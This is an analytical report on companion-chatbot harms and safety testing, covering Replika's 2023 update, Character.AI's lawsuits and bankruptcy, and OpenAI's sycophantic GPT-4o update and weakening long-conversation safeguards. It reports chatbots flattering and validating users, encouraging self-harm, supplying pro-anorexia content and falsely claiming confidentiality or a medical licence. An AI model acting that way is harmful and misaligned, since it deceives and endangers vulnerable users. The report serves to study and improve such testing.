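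The negativity lasted "nearly a month", but the data end at the close of February, so they can't show when it faded. Some of the rise may also have come from people who had rarely posted before and began posting to complain.

Posts with words suggesting poor mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, while posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Anger about money was much more common than explicit signs of mental illness, though a few dozen people in serious distress would still matter. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts classified as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in Replika and 40 to losing their companion altogether.

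Because Reddit posts can't prove that an update caused distress, the team also ran an experiment. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had either left their companion as it was or made it cold and uninterested. Expected mourning averaged 8 out of 100 with no change and 51 with a cold companion. Offering an option to restore the old version lowered expected mourning for the cold companion to 39. Offering the same option when nothing had changed raised it from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. The experiment supports the causal claim better than the posts do, but the participants were predicting their feelings about an imaginary update.

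Boles describes a later version of the research, which covers 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. The share of Replika posts that were negative rose from 13% to 38%. The starting share is lower than in the earlier version, probably because posts were classified differently. Among Replika posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% also mentioned mental health. ChatGPT's users reacted similarly but less strongly when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025.

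To look for the same pattern more widely, Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 of them. On average, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5% when the change took effect, although the plausible range includes no increase. The odds rose about 46% further when the change removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship than when it did not.

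The study measured language on forums, not illness or deaths. It also included most changes only if users had visibly complained, so the average looks worse than it would for ordinary updates. Even so, Replika was evidently not an isolated case. People can grieve for a chatbot without having a clinical disorder, and a systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, cautions that the evidence does not establish dependency on companion chatbots as one.

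### Testing the update before release

Luka could have run the old and new versions of Replika on the same conversations and compared the replies. Testers could have checked that the new filter blocked sexual messages, including disguised ones, and then tried harmless affection, such as a user saying goodnight to a partner or asking for comfort after a funeral. If the new version also responded coldly to these messages, the filter was blocking too much. The free users' complaints suggest that Luka might have found this problem.

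Luka also needed to test the refusals. "Let's change the subject" is a poor answer to a person who believes a partner has just rejected her. Psychologists and a few long-standing users could have compared it with a plain message from Luka saying it had switched off a feature. Testers could also have told the new version that they were in despair over the change, and checked whether it offered help or changed the subject again.

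De Freitas and colleagues recommend testing changes in this way for continuity of identity and relationship, even when the changes are improvements. In another of their experiments, imagining a companion with better language skills raised expected mourning from 14 to 21 out of 100.

Do and colleagues offer a simpler check that needs no conversations at all. It consists of four questions about a planned change:

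- Does it remove or restrict something that users rely on for the relationship?
- Does it directly affect an especially vulnerable group, such as children or people with a mental health condition?
- Will users learn beforehand what is changing and when?
- Will they get practical help, such as a copy of their conversations, access to the old version or a refund?

Replika's update did badly on three of the four questions. On the fourth, the researchers did not count Replika's users as an especially vulnerable group, because the change affected everyone, although the regulator had acted partly to protect children. Luka could have answered all four questions before the update. It would then have had reason to expect distress, but it could not have predicted from the answers how many people would be affected or how badly.

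### Notice, transition and support

The argument that Luka owed its users something rests on what it sold them. It charged $19.99 a month, or up to $299.99 for life, for features that included a partner or spouse. Luka knew that people were forming attachments, because it marketed the app for that purpose.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied five Reddit communities and found that no major platform had deliberately designed how its companions end. According to a forum summary, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, their proposals include advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable copies of conversations.

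Evidence that advance notice helps users is mixed. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning that an immersive AI interaction would end reduced users' feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. Users of the companion app Soulmate got about a week's notice of its closure in 2023, but most of the 58 whom the researcher Jaime Banks surveyed still experienced it as a painful loss, often comparing it to a death. In Do and colleagues' data, poor notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but the odds of lonely language rose about 49% further when users got no practical help. These comparisons are rough because they rest on only 19 cases, unevenly spread.

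A harmful feature should arguably be removed at once. If children are having sexual conversations with an app that can't determine their age, each week of notice prolongs the harm, and an announced deadline might even encourage heavier use. The Garante's order took effect immediately for that reason. A farewell period would also be hard to justify for a chatbot that had encouraged a man to kill himself. Letting users restore the old version doesn't help if that version is the harmful one.

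This is a good argument against delay where the danger is serious. It is a weaker defence of what Luka did, because the regulator's main complaint was about age checks, and Luka might have limited the feature to verified adults. Do and colleagues point out that a change can be justified and still disrupt a relationship. Urgency can excuse a lack of advance notice, but a company can still explain the change. Luka could have switched off erotic role-play on 3 February and told users the same day why, whether the change was permanent, how to get a refund and where to find help if they were struggling.

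## Character.AI: user-made personas, teenage users and bankruptcy

Luka could have checked its update by comparing two versions of Replika. Character.AI is harder to test because its users write many of the characters. Several families sued the company over harm to their children, two of whom had died by suicide. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, settled with the families and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. On 7 and 8 December 2026, a Delaware court will consider whether a new owner may take over the app.

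### A hundred million characters

Character Technologies launched Character.AI on the web in September 2022 and released mobile apps in May 2023. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company, the service had more than 20 million monthly users and, by August 2025, more than 100 million characters. Michigan Public (2024) reported that users had made millions of characters, including imitations of parents, girlfriends and therapists, and some based on ideas such as "unrequited love".

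To create a character, a user gives it a name, a description and some sample dialogue. The company's language model uses this text and the conversation so far to predict what the character would say next. The same model generates replies for both a cartoon dog and a self-described psychologist.

Character.AI can test what all its characters share, such as the sign-up page and the filters, but a character's description can change how the model responds. Suppose a user, who may only want a funny story, creates a ballet teacher who never accepts excuses. A shared filter may catch a message that plainly says the sender is suicidal. But if a girl tells the teacher she skipped lunch before class, the model may praise her discipline because that fits the character.

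A program could send one message to each of the 100 million characters, but it could not cover every conversation they might have, and users keep adding characters. A random sample can miss rare dangers, just as a small pilot can. Even if testers tried 3,000 random characters and found none dangerous, as many as 100,000 of the 100 million could plausibly be dangerous.

It makes more sense to test the most popular characters first, along with those that have worrying names or descriptions. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a reporter who opened an account in 2024 as a 16-year-old and found a character that promoted anorexia, one of many such characters with tens of thousands of user interactions. It recommended a dangerous diet and exercise plan. The platform's warning appeared only afterwards and did not end the conversation. A search of the most-used characters would probably have found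 this one.

The company could also have searched for characters with "therapist", "psychologist" or "doctor" in their names. In December 2024 it strengthened the disclaimer on such characters instead of banning them. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a therapist character that told testers "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". But according to the company's own documentation, it trains its models on users' interactions.

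Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026 over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed medical doctor. The state wants a court to immediately stop what it considers unlicensed medical practice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

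The Kentucky Attorney General summarises her account. Within a month or two of starting to use Character.AI, the boy became withdrawn and began having trouble at school. He had sexual conversations with characters from a television series, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the one he felt he had fallen in love with. He was chatting with it moments before he died.

According to Moen, the defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims and that the app was not a product. Garcia's product liability claims would fail if the app was not a product, because product liability law covers injuries from defective products. Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make Google responsible for the company's conduct.

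On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet from the case and threw out the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She let all the other claims proceed, although the founders could argue again later that a Florida court had no authority over them.

Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company could still argue later, with more evidence, that the output is speech. That argument has some merit, because American courts treat novels and video games as protected speech even when the content is disturbing.

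Conway also held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of defects were the alleged lack of age verification and of tools for reporting problems. This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot that tells a boy for months that it loves him. Garcia could argue that this is a design defect because the company built the chatbot to imitate people, but the harm still came through what the chatbot said.

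No court has resolved the point. The parties told Conway on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and Garcia dropped the case in October. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### The other family suits

Two parents sued Character.AI in Texas in December 2024 on behalf of their children. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, the complaints against the company include reports that children harmed themselves after using the app. Two more suits, filed in Colorado and New York in September 2025, alleged that Character.AI had exposed children to sexual conversations.

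Another Colorado couple, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued that month over the death of their 13-year-old daughter in November 2023. Weeks before she died, she told her favourite character that she was going to write a suicide letter. *60 Minutes* reported in December 2025 that she had said 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app had never alerted her parents or sought help.

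Moen found that the Texas and New York cases and the Montoya case ended in October 2026, as Garcia's did. The New York plaintiff's court filing describes a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", which a California probate court approved in July. A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October, one day before the company filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, so families without a settlement would have had to pursue their claims alongside its other creditors.

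### What Kentucky alleges

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in state court on 8 January 2026. He accuses them of misleading consumers about the app's safety, and seeks civil penalties and a court order requiring changes. Many details in the complaint were blacked out until 7 October, when his office filed an unredacted version.

Horwitz (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes several of the conversations, which Kentucky dates to 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended an extreme and dangerous way to lose weight. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children.

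The circumstances of these conversations are unclear. A user who writes a cruel character and then provokes it will get cruel replies, which is a different failure from a friendly character giving such replies to a lonely teenager. But a filter should catch encouragement of self-harm in either case, because the system can't detect whether a user means what they type.

In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (October 2026), Oberoi reported failing to reproduce the behaviour. This is weak evidence because the company had changed its safeguards since 2025, the same message can get a different reply each time, and one person can try only a few characters.

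Kentucky also cites messages to the company's help centre, including one from March 2025 in which a user reported that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to kill themselves. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, the help centre sent an automated reply saying it would look into the report. If the message is genuine, the company had specific notice of a dangerous chatbot response. It would still have needed to find the character, repeat the conversation and check whether other characters responded the same way, and the automated reply does not show whether anyone did this.

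Kentucky cites the founders' time at Google as evidence of what they knew. Shazeer and De Freitas worked there on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Kentucky says Google's executives decided not to release it because of unresolved safety, ethical and moderation concerns. When asked in April 2023 why Google had held it back, Shazeer said large companies worry about launching "products that can say anything". He said his own plan was to "launch as fast as we can".

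Kentucky also alleges that the founders launched Character.AI in September 2022 without finishing the safety work they had endorsed that February in a paper on LaMDA. The interviews suggest that Shazeer knew the output was unpredictable and put speed first, but they do not show that he expected a chatbot to encourage suicide. Kentucky further alleges that he publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". His answer in the April interview was milder. He talked about how much a large company risks compared with what it might gain.

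Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) cites company figures, from records in Kentucky's case, showing that users had created more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025. On more than 2.1 million of them, about a tenth, the user had given an age under 18. The company therefore knew it had many young users, even without counting those who lied about their age.

Kentucky expects the company to invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues that the law does not apply because the company's model writes the replies. User-made characters complicate this argument because a user may have written the description that made a chatbot cruel, although the user did not write the reply and the company decides which replies its filters let through.

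Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted complaint, but it has said it prioritises users' safety. A Google spokesman told Horwitz that Google had no role in developing Character.AI's products. Google licensed the company's technology in 2024 and rehired its founders.

### Safeguards and the end of open-ended chat for teenagers

Character.AI announced most of its safeguards after Garcia sued. It published the first set on the same day as her complaint, about two years after the service opened.

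| Date | Main change | Gap that Kentucky alleges |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention lifeline, altered models for minors, and a notice after an hour's use | Researchers could click past the help message in a later test |
| December 2024 | Minors may use only characters that staff have reviewed | Users still reported harmful conversations in 2025 |
| March 2025 | Reports for parents on time spent and favourite characters | Parents cannot see the conversations, and a child can switch off the reports by changing an email address |
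| November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Children can give a false birthdate |

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit their time on the app until then. It said the change would keep teenagers safe, and promised them other ways to be creative, such as making videos and stories with characters. By the time of the announcement, several families had sued the company and some states had begun investigating it. Unlike Luka, Character.AI gave users almost four weeks' notice.

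Barring teenagers from open-ended conversations was a much stronger measure than the earlier ones. A filter has to detect each dangerous reply, while the restriction prevents the months-long conversations in which such replies could appear. It also largely avoids the problem of testing millions of characters, at least for children the company correctly identifies as minors.

Until late 2025, Character.AI relied on the birthdate users entered to identify under-18s. It then began introducing what it called age assurance technology, but the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that this does not work and that children know how to get around it. Researchers for *60 Minutes* logged in with a false age after the company had announced the changes. Kentucky also objects to the Stories feature, which still lets under-18s set up scenes, some romantic or violent, between characters.

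### Bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the lawsuits were only one of the reasons it gave. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs.

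Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what protections they wanted in any sale. According to Bot Mutiny, they asked for age checks that don't rely only on a stated birthdate, limits on minors' open-ended chats, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers. They also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before any sale. The states said they had been negotiating similar terms with the company but had not reached agreement before it filed for bankruptcy.

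In the sale, Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, together with certain legal claims. The app, the brand and the models went to auction separately. A year before its offer, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, complaining that the chatbots were sometimes sexually exploitative.

The states objected to the bidding rules, but the judge indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the objections. The company then published a model contract for buyers. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set. Under its terms, the assets would be transferred "as is", and investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious enough problem to affect the deal.

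On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the app. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer was set up in November 2026 and belongs to a venture fund, Octave Fund I. If the court approves both deals, the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

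### Whether the safety limits bind a buyer

Character.AI adopted its restriction on teenagers voluntarily, and the Illinois Attorney General warns in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a future owner could reverse it. The buyer says it is committed to maintaining the company's safety and privacy standards, but this statement of intent does not specify which features will stay or for how long.

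The judge could make the restriction binding by writing it into the order approving the sale. The buyer could also accept it in the contract, or in a settlement with the states.

In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. Such a sale may protect the buyer from old debts and lawsuits, as bankruptcy sales are designed to do, but the buyer must still follow consumer protection law and state laws on companion chatbots when it runs the app. States could sue again if children were harmed, but a binding condition on the sale could prevent some of that harm.

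The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s to the buyer, but this depends on knowing which users are children. The states argue that weak age checks between 2022 and 2025 probably led the company to record many minors as adults, so some of the 21 million accounts in the sale may belong to children. Excluding existing accounts also does not stop more children from signing up.

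Kentucky alleges that the company used children's private disclosures to improve its technology. Jones argues that deleting the conversations would not remove what a model had learned from them, and wants the court to pause the sale of the models and data until it has determined how the company built the models and whether the sale should go ahead. On 20 November the states asked the judge to exclude some sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, had ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data.

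The states' request could conflict with keeping the existing safeguards, because if the buyer had to replace the models, it would need to test the new ones with the filters and characters again. That would be a good reason to delay reopening the app, but not to keep a model the company had no right to build.

### Which failures a checklist would have found

Many of the alleged defects needed no sophisticated testing. Before launch, a tester could have:

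- opened one account with a child's birthdate and another with a false adult one;
- told several characters in plain words that they were suicidal, and checked whether help appeared and the conversation carried on;
- looked for characters that claimed a professional licence or promoted eating disorders;
- reported a dangerous reply and waited to see whether a person answered.

Together these checks would have taken perhaps a day. The company had little need to run the first, because it had designed a sign-up page that accepted any birthdate. The second needed repeating with different characters and after each change to the models. The third would have had to be run regularly, because users added most of the relevant characters after launch.

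An attachment that develops over months is much harder to test for. A chatbot that tells a user it misses him is behaving as a romance character should, and a reviewer who read only that reply would probably pass it. In her complaint, Garcia describes the effect of many such messages on a boy who was also withdrawing from his family and having trouble at school. A simulated user could exchange thousands of messages with the character in an afternoon, but this wouldn't show whether a real user would lose sleep or give up friends.

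Even so, a working crisis response could have helped within these long relationships. If *60 Minutes* is right that the girl in Colorado mentioned her suicidal intent 55 times, the system had 55 chances to interrupt the conversation and offer help. Detecting an explicit statement of that intent does not require understanding the attachment that came before it. Alerting her parents would have been harder, because the company would have needed to know that she was a child and how to contact them.

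The company could have looked for the attachment itself after launch. Kentucky says the company collected conversations, stated ages and data on how long people used the app. Staff could have looked for young users whose time on the app was rising sharply, or who talked to one character late every night, and read some of their conversations with suitable privacy protections. Average use would not have revealed these users, since Kentucky's figures of 2 billion minutes and 20 million users a month work out to only about 100 minutes each. Staff would also have needed a way to tell a teenager who enjoys writing long romances from one who is giving up her friends, since their usage data might look similar.

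## ChatGPT and GPT-4o: a rolled-back update, long conversations and lawsuits

Many people confide in ChatGPT much as Character.AI's users confided in their characters. In 2025 OpenAI admitted two failures that could endanger such people. In April an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken during long conversations. Nine US states and dozens of private plaintiffs have since sued OpenAI. The company denies that ChatGPT caused the death in the best-known case, which no court has yet decided.

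### How the April update changed GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. Engineers first train it on good answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of reply that score highly. The score combines several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

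The April update made several changes at once, including to how GPT-4o used feedback, to its memory and to how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A user says he is putting his savings into a friend's restaurant. A cautious reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while an enthusiastic reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for 20%, the cautious reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the split is 60% to 40%, the enthusiastic reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and the model learns to be more enthusiastic.

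In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People often rate a reply before they have had time to act on it, so a thumbs-up is weak evidence that the advice was good.

The new version complimented users, but OpenAI admitted that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

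### The tests it passed

OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, focused on malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but someone seeking encouragement for a bad idea may mention neither. OpenAI mainly red-teamed its most advanced models and risky new features, and it does not say that it red-teamed this update.

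OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users approved of the replies, so a model that had learned to flatter people would be expected to do well.

Before each release, OpenAI's own experts also talk to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the new version "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but neither was part of its release tests.

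OpenAI therefore had to choose whether to trust good test results or the unease of a few experts. It released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It is easier to criticise in hindsight, and a company that stopped every release over a vague feeling would release very little. But a change in the model's manner was hardly urgent, so OpenAI could have asked the experts to spend another day or two working out what felt wrong.

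### Rollback and new release rules

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it reached all users the next day. The company monitored feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not working as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, and took about 24 hours to do so to avoid causing new faults.

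OpenAI had not announced the update, because it had expected the change to be subtle. It now promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It also said it would:

- treat personality, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the measurable results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give more weight to what expert testers notice;
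- sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.

The first rule addresses the mistake most directly, because it would have made the experts' unease grounds for stopping the update. It still depends on managers' willingness to overrule good metrics. Outsiders also can't easily check whether OpenAI follows the rule, because quietly delayed releases leave little public trace.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

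On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly offer a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards.

OpenAI did not explain why this happens. One plausible reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. A message about suicide makes up most of a new conversation, but only a small part of a friendly one that is already four hundred messages long. The earlier replies in that long conversation may also make the model more likely to answer in the same warm and agreeable style.

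Single-message tests can't detect this, because each one starts a new conversation, when the safeguards work best. A tester could get good replies to a thousand statements of suicidal intent without learning how ChatGPT responds 400 messages into a conversation. A longer test also has to continue after ChatGPT first gives the right answer.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If a chatbot handles 99% of dangerous messages safely and its failures are independent, a user who sends 100 such messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

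OpenAI also admitted faults unrelated to the length of conversations. The filters meant to block harmful replies sometimes rated content as less serious than it was. OpenAI also gave the example of a user who says he can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have shown him that he is invincible. ChatGPT might not treat this as dangerous and could reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. A tester could have found that fault with one message. In another post, which introduced reminders to take breaks, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

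In September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, and would introduce parental controls within a month.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimates how many people these failures could affect. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which corresponds to the 1.2 million people Insel mentions. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be roughly 560,000 people in the same user base, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

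These figures are estimates from software that looks for warning signs, not diagnoses. OpenAI cautions that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. For example, if 15 of 10,000 users are at risk, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 13 of the 15 and 100 others. The true numbers could be lower because of such false alarms, or higher because a detector would miss people who hide their distress.

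### Test scores before and after October 2025

In August 2025 GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions. Its scores are the share of replies that another language model judged not to break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | August version | October version | Available when the August version launched? |
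|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | No |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | No |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | Yes |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | Yes |

The August version scored worst on the two subjects for which OpenAI had no test at launch. It launched more than three months after the company had promised to make behaviour part of its release decisions. Developers tend to fix what they measure, so this pattern suggests that the missing tests mattered.

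The improvement is probably smaller in everyday use than the table implies. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowered the older version's scores. Even a slightly different model might have scored higher, because it would not have failed on exactly the same cases. OpenAI estimates that in real conversations the update reduced undesirable replies by 65% for both suicide and severe mental health symptoms, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

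Clinicians also compared the October version with GPT-4o. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that the October version gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in mental health conversations, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many undesirable replies remained.

The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A score of 92.6% therefore means that 92.6% of a model's replies met OpenAI's definition of a good reply, and an individual psychiatrist might approve of a different share. The tests still have some use, because clinicians probably disagree more often about subtle replies than about plainly dangerous ones.

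OpenAI also built a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The company says its latest models stayed over 95% reliable as these conversations grew longer.

### Testing for gradual risk in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It published results in May in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The new tests cover requests that look harmless on their own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress.

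OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in conversations about harming other people. It does not give the scores before or after. If it means that the share of safe replies rose by half, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, because the new one can't exceed 100%. At least a third of the replies would then have been unsafe before the improvement, although OpenAI had reported 95% reliability seven months earlier on a different set of tests. The May tests were evidently harder, perhaps because the danger emerged more gradually.

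OpenAI also addressed warning signs spread across separate conversations. A model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time when there is a serious concern. With the summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, gave safe replies 39% more often in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% more often in cases of possible harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could lead ChatGPT to misjudge a user's later questions.

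### Replacing GPT-4o

OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Even so, some users mourned GPT-4o, much as Replika's users had mourned their companions.

This complicates any test that relies on users' opinions. Some of what people missed in GPT-4o may have been the agreeableness that OpenAI was trying to reduce, so the users a safer model is meant to protect can rate it lower. By October 2025 OpenAI was also moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Someone attached to a particular model could feel rejected if the tone of the replies suddenly changed at a painful moment.

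### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims strict product liability and negligence, both for the design of ChatGPT and for a failure to warn users. PC Gamer reports that they allege ChatGPT told Adam his thoughts were valid and, from early 2025, gave him information about methods of suicide.

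The Raines blame a rushed release. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch in 2024 to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Policy Press describes a further allegation that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. In a separate case, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week. It quotes an employee as saying that the company had "planned the launch after-party" before it knew whether the model was safe.

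The Raines also allege that OpenAI tested almost entirely with isolated prompts. If so, several more months of the same tests would still have missed what happens late in a long conversation. They base this allegation on the published test report for GPT-5, a later model, so the report is only indirect evidence about GPT-4o. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a new set of long test conversations, which is consistent with the allegation but doesn't prove that the company had no such tests before.

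OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI's lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to other people, including some he trusted. OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, since its policies forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm.

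Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are clearly relevant to causation, but the 100 referrals are harder to interpret. They show that one safeguard worked many times. However, OpenAI had already acknowledged that ChatGPT can suggest a hotline early in a conversation and give an unsafe answer later. A test that only counted referrals would have given such a conversation a high score.

The misuse argument is a weak excuse for a gap in testing. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and it checked their answers to questions about suicide before release, so it evidently expected some users to ask. Whether Adam's use was legally foreseeable is a separate question for the court.

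The case is one of 12 in the coordinated San Francisco proceeding. OpenAI supported the coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The Superior Court of California paused all 12 cases until the new proceeding had its own judge. On 1 December 2026, KQED still described OpenAI's liability as an open question.

### Later private suits

Seven more plaintiffs sued in California in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the cases concern six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". When their lawyers asked for the cases to be coordinated, they also objected to ChatGPT's persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and tendency to prolong conversations.

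Others have sued over delusions and medical advice. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who says he delayed medical care on ChatGPT's advice until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

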